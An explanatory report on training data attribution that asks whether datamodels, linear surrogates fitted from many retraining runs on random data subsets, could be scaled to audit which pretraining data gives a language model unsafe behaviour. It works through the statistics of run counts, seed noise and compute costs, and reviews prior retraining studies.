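# Can surrogate models fitted by retraining scale to language model pretraining?

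## What is a datamodel, and what does it take to fit one?

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts how a machine learning model would behave if trained on different data. To build one, researchers train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random part of the training set, record how each model behaves, and fit a function that predicts the behaviour from the data. The method is a form of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for image classifiers, drawing on surrogate modelling, an older technique in which a simpler approximation replaces a process too complicated to study directly.

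Fitting a datamodel takes a great many training runs. A small image classifier trains in seconds, but a single pretraining run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Whether datamodels, or a cheaper substitute, can work for language models matters most to people who want to know which training data gave a model an unsafe behaviour.

### The function and its parts

Let S be a training set of n items. Let A be the learning algorithm, which covers everything about training except the data, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the number of passes. Let x be the target, such as one test image, one passage of text or a whole set of test questions. For any subset S′ of S, the target behaviour f(x; S′) is the number obtained by training a model on S′ with A and then measuring it on x. It might be the loss on a passage (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) or the percentage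 of answers to a set of questions that are misaligned, meaning they go against what the developers intended. A subset run is one training run on part of the data, followed by the measurement.

Each value of f costs a full training run, and a set of n items has 2ⁿ subsets. The datamodel g is the cheap stand-in. It ignores what the items contain and takes as its input only a record of which ones were present: an inclusion vector z, with a 1 for every item in the subset and a 0 for every item left out. Ilyas and colleagues chose about the plainest function available, a weighted sum:

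g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

The weight θᵢ is the predicted effect of including item i. The predicted effect of removing a group R of items is minus the sum of their weights. The actual change after retraining without R, f(x; S without R) − f(x; S), is the counterfactual effect, and fidelity is how closely the predictions match it.

It is not obvious that a weighted sum can predict the result of training a neural network, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps, each depending on the last. The sum doesn't represent any of those steps. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they had "very little justification" for the linear form in advance, and they defend it by the accuracy of its predictions.

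### Fitting, step by step

1. Choose a fraction α between 0 and 1, and draw m random subsets of the training set, each holding αn items.
2. Train a fresh model on each subset, with the same algorithm every time.
3. Measure the target behaviour of each model, and store it beside the inclusion vector of its subset.
4. Set some of these pairs aside for tuning and testing.
5. Find the weights that best predict the stored outputs from the inclusion vectors.

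The last step is an ordinary regression with one addition. It minimises

(1/m) Σⱼ [g(zⱼ) − f(x; Sⱼ)]² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

where j runs over the subset runs and i over the training items. The second term is an L1 penalty. It charges for every bit of weight and so pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the expectation that any one prediction depends on few training items. The penalty matters a good deal when there are tens of thousands of weights to estimate. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a regression on 300,000 models with no penalty predicted new subsets worse than a regression on 10,000 models with a well-chosen one.

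The choice of output also matters. For each test image, they recorded the classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct category minus its highest score for any wrong one. Recording only whether the classifier was right would have worked less well, because more than 30% of the test images in one of their datasets were always classified correctly or always incorrectly, whatever subset the model was trained on. A regression can't learn how the training data affects an output that never varies.

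Datamodels for different targets can use the same trained models. Fitting one for another test image requires only measuring each model's output on that image and running another regression, so the total compute depends mainly on the number of training runs and very little on the number of targets.

### A toy example

Take a training set of four documents, A to D, and let the target behaviour be the percentage of misaligned answers on some test. With α = 0.5 each run uses two documents, which allows six different subsets. Suppose the six runs give these invented results:

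| Documents in the run | Inclusion vector (A, B, C, D) | Measured output | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 10.5 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| A, D | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B, C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C, D | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

A regression with a very light L1 penalty gives a constant of about 4 and weights of 6.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and −2.5 for D. Document A raises the rate, D lowers it, and B and C have no effect.

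Every run contains exactly two documents, so adding one point to all four weights and subtracting two points from the constant would leave all six predictions unchanged. Least squares alone therefore has no unique solution. The L1 penalty selects the solution with the smallest total absolute weight, which here sets B and C to zero.

The datamodel predicts 4 + 6.5 − 2.5 = 8% for all four documents together and 1.5% for the same set without A. Both predictions are extrapolations, since no run used three or four documents. The fit also misses four of the six measurements by half a percentage point. This could be because of chance variation between training runs or because the documents' effects do not simply add up, and one run per subset is not enough to tell which.

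The effects of individual documents often aren't additive. If B were a near copy of A, either one might be enough to produce the behaviour, and removing A would then change nothing as long as B stayed. A linear datamodel gives each document a fixed effect regardless of which others are present, so it tends to split the credit between the copies and predict a drop when one is removed. It also has trouble with pairs of documents, since two that do nothing separately can have an effect together.

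In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) compared linear datamodels with ones that allow for interactions between groups of training items, where each group is included or left out as a unit. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variation on new subsets, and the one with interactions explained 66.8%. On an artificial reasoning task, built so that groups would duplicate or depend on one another, the better of their datamodels with interactions cut the linear datamodel's error by 89%. So the linear form can be a tolerable approximation or a poor one, depending on the data.

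### The original experiments

Ilyas and colleagues used two collections of images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and their part of Functional Map of the World (FMoW) has 21,404 satellite images in 62 categories of land use. The number of models they trained depended on α:

| Fraction α | CIFAR-10 models | FMoW models | Accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
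| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | none | 71.6% |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 89.6% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 91.8% |

In the CIFAR-10 column, each image appears in about 150,000 runs at α = 0.1 and is missing from about 150,000 at α = 0.75. Estimating an image's effect requires enough runs with it and enough without it, and α = 0.5 provides both with the fewest runs.

A CIFAR-10 model at α = 0.5 took 17 seconds to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training all 300,000 models would therefore take about 59 days on one A100, or roughly a week on a machine with eight. That is feasible for a university laboratory only because each run is so short.

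For subsets that had played no part in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. It was this high partly because each "actual" margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, so the datamodel was predicting an average rather than the result of any one run. The correlation also pools all the test images. Easy images get high margins from almost any subset, so some of the agreement reflects differences between images rather than the effect of the training data. The predictions were still accurate for the few individual images that the researchers plotted separately.

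Removing chosen images instead of random ones is a harder test and closer to what an investigator needs. For a sample of test images, the researchers removed groups of training images, including those with the highest weights, those with the lowest, and those picked by other attribution methods. The groups on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10 images to 1,280, or 2.6% of the training set. The researchers retrained up to 20 times without each group. Predicted and true effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, where datamodels with α = 0.75 gave the best results. Larger removals, up to a fifth of CIFAR-10, gave more scattered results, though the correlation stayed high.

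For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using these weights (0.4% of the total) was enough to make newly trained models misclassify the test image on average. Retraining confirmed the great majority of these cases, which is the main reason to treat the weights as estimates of causal effect and not just measures of similarity.

The effects a datamodel can detect also depend on α. Suppose the model is tested on a picture of a plane against a blue sky, and the training set has hundreds of similar pictures. If every subset keeps 90% of the data, plenty of those pictures always remain, so the output barely changes and no single picture gets any weight, even though together they have a large effect. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the similar pictures at once, which reveals their joint effect. But if the output on an unusual image depends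 on three particular training pictures, small subsets will nearly always lack some of them, and their effect will be hard to distinguish from the general variation. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a low α is better for detecting effects spread over large groups, while effects that depend on a few examples call for a high one. Someone who doesn't know in advance which kind to expect may need more than one pool of models, each trained with a different α.

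### Seed noise and the linear datamodeling score

Two models trained on exactly the same data will still differ. Random numbers set the starting weights and the order in which the data arrive, and the differences that result are seed noise. No function of the training data can predict them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction accordingly:

expected error = [g(z) − average f]² + variance of f around its average

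where the average is over training runs on the same subset. More subset runs or a better regression can shrink the first term. The second is a floor. When Ilyas and colleagues plotted the error of their datamodels against the number of models, they drew this floor on the same graph, since even a perfect datamodel could not go below it.

A common yardstick has to deal with this noise as well. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works for any method that gives each training item a weight, whether the weights come from retraining or from a shortcut such as gradients. Draw m new random subsets S₁ to Sₘ, retrain on each, and compute

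LDS = ρ( [f(x; S₁), …, f(x; Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

Here g(Sⱼ) is the sum of the method's weights for the items in Sⱼ, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the gaps between values. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. With many targets, the score is the mean of the per-target scores, so differences between easy and hard targets cannot inflate it.

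Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained five models on each to average out some of the noise, so the scoring alone took 500 training runs. A method whose predicted effects are all ten times too large can still get an LDS of 1, and a good LDS on random halves doesn't guarantee good predictions when someone removes one particular source.

Seed noise also drags the score down, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect. Let ν be the variance that comes from seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset, and let R be the number of models per subset. Then

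measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R)

The formula holds exactly for the Pearson correlation and, in their tests, very nearly for the rank correlation. For CIFAR-10 they found a typical ν of 3.43, which means that the seed moved the output more than the choice of data did. A perfect predictor would score only about 0.47 with one model per subset, and 0.77 with five. For two small language models ν was much lower, at 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With one model per subset, a perfect predictor would score about 0.92 for BERT and 0.85 for GPT-2.

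The low ratios are encouraging, but they come from fine-tuning runs that all began from the same pretrained weights, so they don't reflect the noise of pretraining from a random start. Vary and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the number of training runs in any setting. Two models per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, and the correction reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer runs.

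### A class of models, not one model

A datamodel predicts an average over seeds, so it describes the class of models that a training recipe can produce from a given dataset. Ilyas and colleagues state explicitly that their method studies such classes and not specific models. This suits a developer who is deciding what data to leave out of the next training run, because that run will have a new seed.

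An investigator is usually studying one particular model, the one people are using. Suppose it gives misaligned answers 8% of the time, while models retrained on the same data would average 2%. A datamodel can apportion the 2% among the training items. The other six percentage points may come from the random seed, or from a document that mattered only because of when it appeared in training, and a datamodel of average behavior cannot distinguish the two.

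Even for a whole class of models, the average can hide important effects of removing data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and examines how removing data changes the whole distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. In a safety setting, removing a data source might lead most runs to produce a harmless model and a few to produce a very bad one, with the same average as before. A standard datamodel would give that source a weight of about zero.

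Ilyas and Engstrom propose single-model attribution, in which one fixes the starting weights, the data order and every other source of chance, then tries to predict what the same run would have produced with some items removed. The noise term vanishes, and all remaining variation is due to data. This task is more demanding than predicting the average over runs, because someone who could do it perfectly could recover the average by repeating it over many seeds, while someone who knew only the average would know little about any one run.

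It also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change to the data changes the result proportionately more. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no simple sum of weights will predict the outcomes of those procedures well. Fixing the seed removes the randomness but does not make the result easy to predict.

### What an audit of pretraining data asks

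Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of web pages, books and code. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selective set of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations and worked tasks, and preference training pushes it towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. Users interact only with the model produced by the last stage, so strictly, computing f(x; S′) for pretraining data means pretraining on the changed set S′, repeating every later stage, and then measuring the final model's behaviour.

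A safety auditor wants to know whether, and how often, a model would still behave a certain way if certain material had not been in its pretraining data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) give a simple version of this question in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, where they ask whether removing a data source would increase toxicity. In the notation above, the auditor wants f(x; S without R) − f(x; S), where x is a test for the unsafe behaviour and R is the suspect material. Often the auditor also has to find R among billions of documents.

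Searching the data for text that resembles the behaviour takes much less compute, but it can miss the text that caused the behaviour. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on short abstracts and tested it on facts. When they retrained it without the abstracts that the benchmark listed as stating those facts, accuracy fell by only 12%. When they instead removed the abstracts that their gradient-based method had identified as causes, accuracy fell by 34%. The model could apparently work out many of the answers from abstracts that never stated them, perhaps by combining other facts or copying a pattern of wording. Similarly, an auditor who deleted every document describing an unsafe behaviour and retrained the model could find that it still shows the behaviour.

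## How many runs would a language model need, and what would they cost?

The compute needed to fit a datamodel is the number of subset runs times the compute per run, and these two factors are largely separate. The number of runs depends on how small an effect someone wants to detect and how noisy the output is. The compute per run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. The best-value pool for CIFAR-10 took 300,000 short runs, but a language model, whose runs are longer, would not necessarily need as many.

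### Counting the runs

Suppose each training item enters each run independently with probability α. The simplest estimate of an item's weight is the average output of the runs that included it, minus the average output of the runs that left it out. Out of m runs, about αm include the item and (1 − α)m don't. Let σ be the standard deviation of the output from run to run, setting aside the effect of the item itself. An average over k runs has a variance of σ²/k, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances:

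variance of the weight ≈ σ²/(αm) + σ²/((1 − α)m) = σ² / (mα(1 − α))

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate. For a true effect β to stand z standard errors clear of zero, the number of runs has to be about

m ≈ z²σ² / (β²α(1 − α))

With α = 0.5 and z = 3, detecting an effect of 0.1σ takes 9 / (0.01 × 0.25) = 3,600 runs, and detecting one of 0.01σ takes 360,000. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

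For example, suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers varies by two percentage points from run to run. With 3,600 runs, the detection threshold would be 0.2 points. A document or source that moves the rate by exactly that much would still be missed about half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 5,900 runs.

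Part of σ is seed noise. Another part comes from the other items, which also enter and leave the training subset at random, and a regression can remove much of this if there are enough runs. The rest is sampling error in the test. Asking each model more questions reduces that error, and testing a model costs little compared with training it. When fitting a datamodel, it is better to train each model on a new subset than to train several on the same one, because new subsets average out the seed noise just as well and also vary the other items.

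The records of nanochat, a small open-source project for training language models, show how much seed noise affects its main benchmark, CORE, which combines 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, seven runs of the same command scored between 0.251 and 0.268, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. If seed noise were the only source of σ, detecting a data source that moves the score by 0.005 would take about 40 runs, and detecting one that moves it by 0.001 would take about 1,000.

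Those seven runs also used the same data order. The project's author found that other orders gave somewhat better scores, so the full seed noise is probably larger. The same notes describe the model's loss on held-out text as smoother and less noisy than CORE. An auditor who finds a smooth measure of an unsafe behaviour may therefore need far fewer runs, provided the measure still tracks the behaviour.

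### More items than runs

The formula has no term for the number of items, because each run tests all of them at once. About half the runs include document A and half don't, and the same runs split differently for document B. So 3,600 runs can estimate the weight of one item or of a million, each with about the same standard error. Testing a million items one at a time would take a separate set of runs for each.

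Testing many items creates false alarms, though. With z = 3, an item with no effect passes the threshold about 0.27% of the time. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would produce about 135 false alarms. A training set of 550 billion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has 550 million documents and would produce about 1.5 million false alarms.

The usual remedy is a higher threshold. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a z of about 4.9 for 50,000 items and about 6.5 for 550 million. For an effect of 0.1σ, the number of runs rises from 3,600 to roughly 9,600 for 50,000 items and 17,000 for 550 million. Searching an entire pretraining set therefore takes less than five times as many runs as testing a single item, as long as the effect is the same size. An auditor could also keep a lower threshold, accept some false alarms, and check the leading candidates by retraining without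 them.

Estimating all the weights together by ordinary regression also requires at least as many runs as there are weights. With fewer runs, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. Fewer runs can be enough if the weights are sparse, meaning that only a few differ from zero. As a rough rule from the theory of sparse regression, if only k of n items matter, the number of runs needed to find them grows in proportion to k × log(n/k) rather than n. With 100 important documents among 550 million, that comes to a few thousand runs, provided each effect is large enough to pass the test above.

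The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. With an L1 penalty, Ilyas and colleagues fitted a better surrogate from 10,000 runs than from 300,000 without one, even though they had 50,000 weights to estimate. The regression itself took substantial computation, and they wrote their own software for it because the standard software needed too much memory or ran too slowly. A regression over hundreds of millions of documents would be harder still, but it would probably take little computation compared with the training.

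Sparsity can't help when a behaviour depends a little on almost every document. Suppose that n = 550 million documents each shift the output by the same amount β in the same direction, and that there is no seed noise. When α = 0.5, randomly including documents makes the output vary with a standard deviation of σ = β√n/2. Each document's effect is therefore 2σ/√n, which is less than a ten-thousandth of σ. The formula then gives m = 9n, or about five billion runs. A full regression would need fewer runs than comparing averages, but still about one per document.

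Most documents probably have effects this small on most behaviours. Nearly everything in an ordinary web page also appears in some form in thousands of others, so a model trained without it learns much the same things. The exceptions are documents with content found nowhere else. For example, if only one page contains a certain password, that page could account for all of the model's ability to complete it.

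The formula gives only four runs for an effect of 3σ, but four runs could not identify the page. They allow only 16 patterns of presence and absence, so about 34 million other documents would share the page's pattern. The number of patterns doubles with each run, and it takes about 30 runs before the expected number of other documents with the same pattern drops below one. Rare, strong causes therefore take the fewest runs to find, if the behaviour they cause is known and measurable. For other causes, researchers usually combine documents into groups, which have larger effects and are far fewer.

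### Pricing the runs

The rental costs below are based on the hourly price of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor that succeeded the A100. That price was $2.74 in mid-October 2026 in an index of completed rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the median advertised price of $3.53 instead would raise all the rental costs by 29%.

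The CIFAR-10 pool at α = 0.5 took about 1,400 A100-hours. Even at the price of the newer chip, that is less than $4,000.

Small language models cost almost as little to train. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to a fixed loss in the shortest time. This version has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a starting time of 45 minutes on eight H100s in early 2024. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* gives a record of 77.5 seconds. At that speed, a run costs about 47 cents.

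Matching the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, costs more. Willison (2026) quotes nanochat's creator, Andrej Karpathy, who reached a slightly higher CORE score than GPT-2 in January 2026 for about $73, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early March, the run took 2.02 hours and cost $48, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), and the project's notes list a time of 1.80 hours a few days later. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project, lists a newer record of 1.65 hours from 14 March. At either of the latest two times, a run costs roughly $40.

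For a more capable model, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report about 20,000 H100-hours per run for 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. It is possible to check this with a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study by the research group Epoch AI:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour

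By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² in all. The chip's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Finishing in 20,000 chip-hours would mean averaging 32% of that speed. This fraction, called utilisation, is within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the run costs about $55,000.

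The cost of a single frontier run, one that produces a leading laboratory's best model, is much less certain because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released from its 2024 spending cost about $500 million in total. In another Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The table uses $1 billion as an illustrative figure.

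| Model trained in each run | Price per run | 500 runs | 3,600 runs | 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, half the data | 1 cent | $6 | $47 | $3,900 |
| Language model, 124 million parameters | 47 cents | $240 | $1,700 | $140,000 |
| Language model, GPT-2 grade | $40 | $20,000 | $144,000 | $12 million |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | $55,000 | $27 million | $197 million | $16 billion |
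| Frontier language model | $1 billion | $500 billion | $3.6 trillion | $300 trillion |
| *Smallest effect detectable (α = 0.5, z = 3)* | | *0.27σ* | *0.1σ* | *0.01σ* |

A university group could now afford a pool of 300,000 runs for the smallest language model, and a well-funded one could afford 3,600 runs of a GPT-2-grade model. At 6.9 billion parameters, even 500 runs would be a major project for anyone but a large company. No plausible error in the assumed frontier price would make 500 frontier runs affordable. A company that owns its chips would pay less than these rental prices, but the difference is too small to change these conclusions. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the cost of hardware and energy.

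Someone who already suspects one data source can test it without a pool, by training two models with the source and two without. If removing the source would shift the behaviour by 3σ, these four runs should be enough to detect the difference, though they give only a rough estimate of σ. At 6.9 billion parameters, the four runs would cost about $220,000.

### How subset size changes the price

The language-model rows assume that every run is full length. If each run uses half the text and stops when it has read it, the price is about half. In general a run on a fraction α costs about α times the full price. Multiplying this by the formula for m gives the total cost in full-length runs:

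mα ≈ z²σ² / (β²(1 − α))

For an effect of 0.1σ at z = 3, the options compare as follows:

| Fraction α | Number of runs | Equivalent in full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | about 91,000 | about 90,000 |

So half-size subsets need the fewest runs, but small subsets need the least computation. For α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 models when the subsets were smaller. Each of these three pools took as much computation as 150,000 runs on the full dataset, if the time per run is proportional to the data.

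A smaller α saves money, but it also changes β and σ. A language model trained on a tenth of the text is weaker, and it may react differently to a given document or not show the behaviour at all. An auditor usually wants to know what would happen if one source were missing and everything else stayed, which corresponds to an α close to 1, the most expensive end of the table. Some experiments also keep the length of training fixed by repeating the remaining documents, as Tice and colleagues did when they filtered their data. Each run then costs as much as training on the full dataset, however small the subset.

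### Spreading the cost over many behaviours

Any number of target behaviours can use the same pool, so they can share the prices in the cost table. Ilyas and colleagues used each CIFAR-10 pool to fit a datamodel for every training and test image, 60,000 in total. The processor time for the α = 0.5 pool came to 85 seconds per datamodel.

For safety work, the best argument for building a pool of models may be that it can be used to study unsafe behaviours that are discovered later, as they often are, after a model is finished. If the developer had kept 500 models trained on random parts of the same data, an investigator could run a new test on all of them and fit a datamodel without any further pretraining. Storage is not an obstacle, because 500 models with 6.9 billion parameters each take up about seven terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

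A pool belongs to one training set and one training recipe, so a developer who changes either for the next model has to work out how much the old pool still applies. Some behaviours appear only after fine-tuning, and to test for them the developer has to fine-tune every model in the pool, though this takes far less compute than pretraining. The regression can also separate only the effects of the units the developer chose when building the pool. If those units were whole websites, no later analysis of the pool can recover the effects of single pages.

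### Falling prices

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Karpathy calculates that the cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The record time for training the smallest GPT-2 in speedruns has fallen roughly 35-fold since early 2024. Image classifiers also train faster now. Fulcrum, a group that tests AI systems on AI research, reports in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* that a CIFAR-10 classifier can reach 94% accuracy in 1.83 seconds on one A100. The half-data runs of Ilyas and colleagues took 17 seconds each. At the new speed, 300,000 runs would take about 150 A100-hours.

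AI systems found several of the latest improvements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the CIFAR-10 record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images first, and Recursive's automated research system cut the language-model record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. An automated research program found the changes behind nanochat's 1.80-hour run.

If prices at 6.9 billion parameters also fell 2.5-fold a year, 3,600 runs would drop from $197 million to $1 million in just under six years. But these trends may overstate the savings for a datamodel. Someone trying to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible can switch to better training text, and nanochat's largest single gain after January came from a new dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. An auditor has to use the text that the target model was trained on. Improvements in software and chips still help, but a large change to the training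 method might make the cheaper runs respond to the data differently than the original did.

Rental prices have contributed little to the recent fall. Nanochat's estimates from early 2026 used about $3 per H100-hour, not much above the October index price of $2.74, which had risen 4.6% in a month.

### The research budget

Final training runs are also only a small part of what a laboratory spends on developing models. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, though these two estimates have wide error bars. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares of spending differ from shares of computation because experiments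 tend to use chips less efficiently.

At October 2026 prices, 500 runs of smaller models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, would cost about half a percent of OpenAI's $5 billion budget, and 3,600 runs would cost about 4%. But the 3,600 runs would cost more than the $141 million MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the year Denain and Wu examined. Whether a pool of this size is affordable therefore depends heavily on who is paying, and outside auditors generally have much less money than the companies they would audit.

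A laboratory might not have to pay the full cost of these runs. It already trains many small and medium-sized models to compare designs, and these could also serve as subset runs if it varied their training data at random. However, the differences in design would add noise, and the effect of the data might change from one design to another.

### Frontier runs keep growing

None of this makes a pool of frontier runs much more affordable, because frontier runs are also getting more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that their hardware and energy cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The price of matching GPT-2 has fallen at almost exactly the same rate. If both trends hold, the ratio between the cost of a frontier run and the cost of a run at a fixed level of ability grows about sixfold every year. Any given small model becomes cheaper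 to train thousands of times, but also less like the models people use.

Budgets are also growing, possibly faster than the price of a run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Laboratories could use the extra capacity to repeat their runs, but they have strong commercial reasons to use it for larger models and for serving customers.

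Epoch AI reports that Anthropic paid just under $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If Anthropic spent all of that on subset runs at $1 billion each, leaving nothing for serving customers or other research, it could afford about 40 runs a year. That would be enough to detect only effects of about 0.95σ or more.

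## What has retraining language models from scratch shown so far?

Researchers can use a fixed amount of compute to pretrain a small model many times or a large one a few times. Many runs let them vary the data at random and estimate the effects of single documents, but only in models much weaker than the ones people use. If they train a more capable model instead, they can compare only a handful of training sets that they chose in advance.

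### Hundreds of small models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) came close to fitting datamodels for language. They took about two million documents each from news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of its documents.

They wanted to know which documents a model memorises, in the sense that it predicts the text well only if it has trained on that text. For a document x, they defined

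mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the text before them. About 100 of the 400 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. This is the same difference between two averages that gives the simplest estimate of a datamodel weight, with the document's own text as the target. The definition is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as a reference point for newer measures.

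Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages that mix languages, had the highest scores. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised the accuracy on its text by 65 percentage points. Reports of particular events often had middling scores. Pages built from a template scored close to zero, because the models that weren't trained on one such page were trained on others like it. Among the about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

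To check whether 400 runs were enough, Zhang and colleagues split the models into separate sets, ranked the documents by memorisation within each set, and compared the rankings. Rankings from sets of six models varied a good deal. With 96 models per set, the rank correlation was already levelling off near 1. A few hundred runs are therefore enough to rank two million documents reliably, at least by how much training on each document affects the prediction of that document's text.

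An auditor needs to know how a training document affects a model's behavior on other text, and the results on this were much more limited. Using the same models, the researchers estimated how each training document changed accuracy on held-out articles. For most of these articles, no single document had a noticeable effect. The largest effects came from near copies. One held-out article was identical to a training article except for its web address, and training on the copy raised accuracy by 38 points. Training on a report of an ice hockey game raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same game by about 7 points. When the effect was below 2 points, the researchers could see no relationship between the two documents.

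The size of the pool explains part of this. By the formula for the variance of a weight, 400 runs with α = 0.25 give a standard error of about 0.12σ. Searching two million documents with a 5% chance of any false alarm requires a z of about 5.6, so an effect must be at least roughly 0.65σ to be detected. Zhang and colleagues judged full datamodels infeasible, citing the 300,000 models that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. This comparison overstates the difficulty, since a regression with an L1 penalty can work with many fewer runs than items. Still, no regression on 400 runs could have recovered effects as small as most of these probably were.

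Each model was also trained on its documents 60 times, whereas a large language model is typically trained on most of its text once or a few times. Accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes, and memorisation grew with every further pass. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show strong influence between documents that share an idea but no wording. Their models were too small to test this, but that kind of influence matters most for a behaviour such as deception.

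### Thousands of reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained many more models under more realistic conditions. They studied membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given document was in a model's training data. The strongest methods need reference models trained with and without the document, so the researchers pretrained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and one billion parameters. Each run used a random half of a pool of up to about 100 million documents from C4, a large collection of web pages.

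Most of their attacks used 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given document. The attack fits a bell curve to the document's losses in each half and checks which curve better matches its loss in the target model. Success is usually measured by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the attack scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

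When the models read their text once, in the amount that a common scaling rule recommends for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at one billion. More reference models would hardly have helped, because doubling the number from 256 to 512 improved the score by only 0.2%. Repeating the data did raise the AUC, from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes for a model with 140 million parameters.

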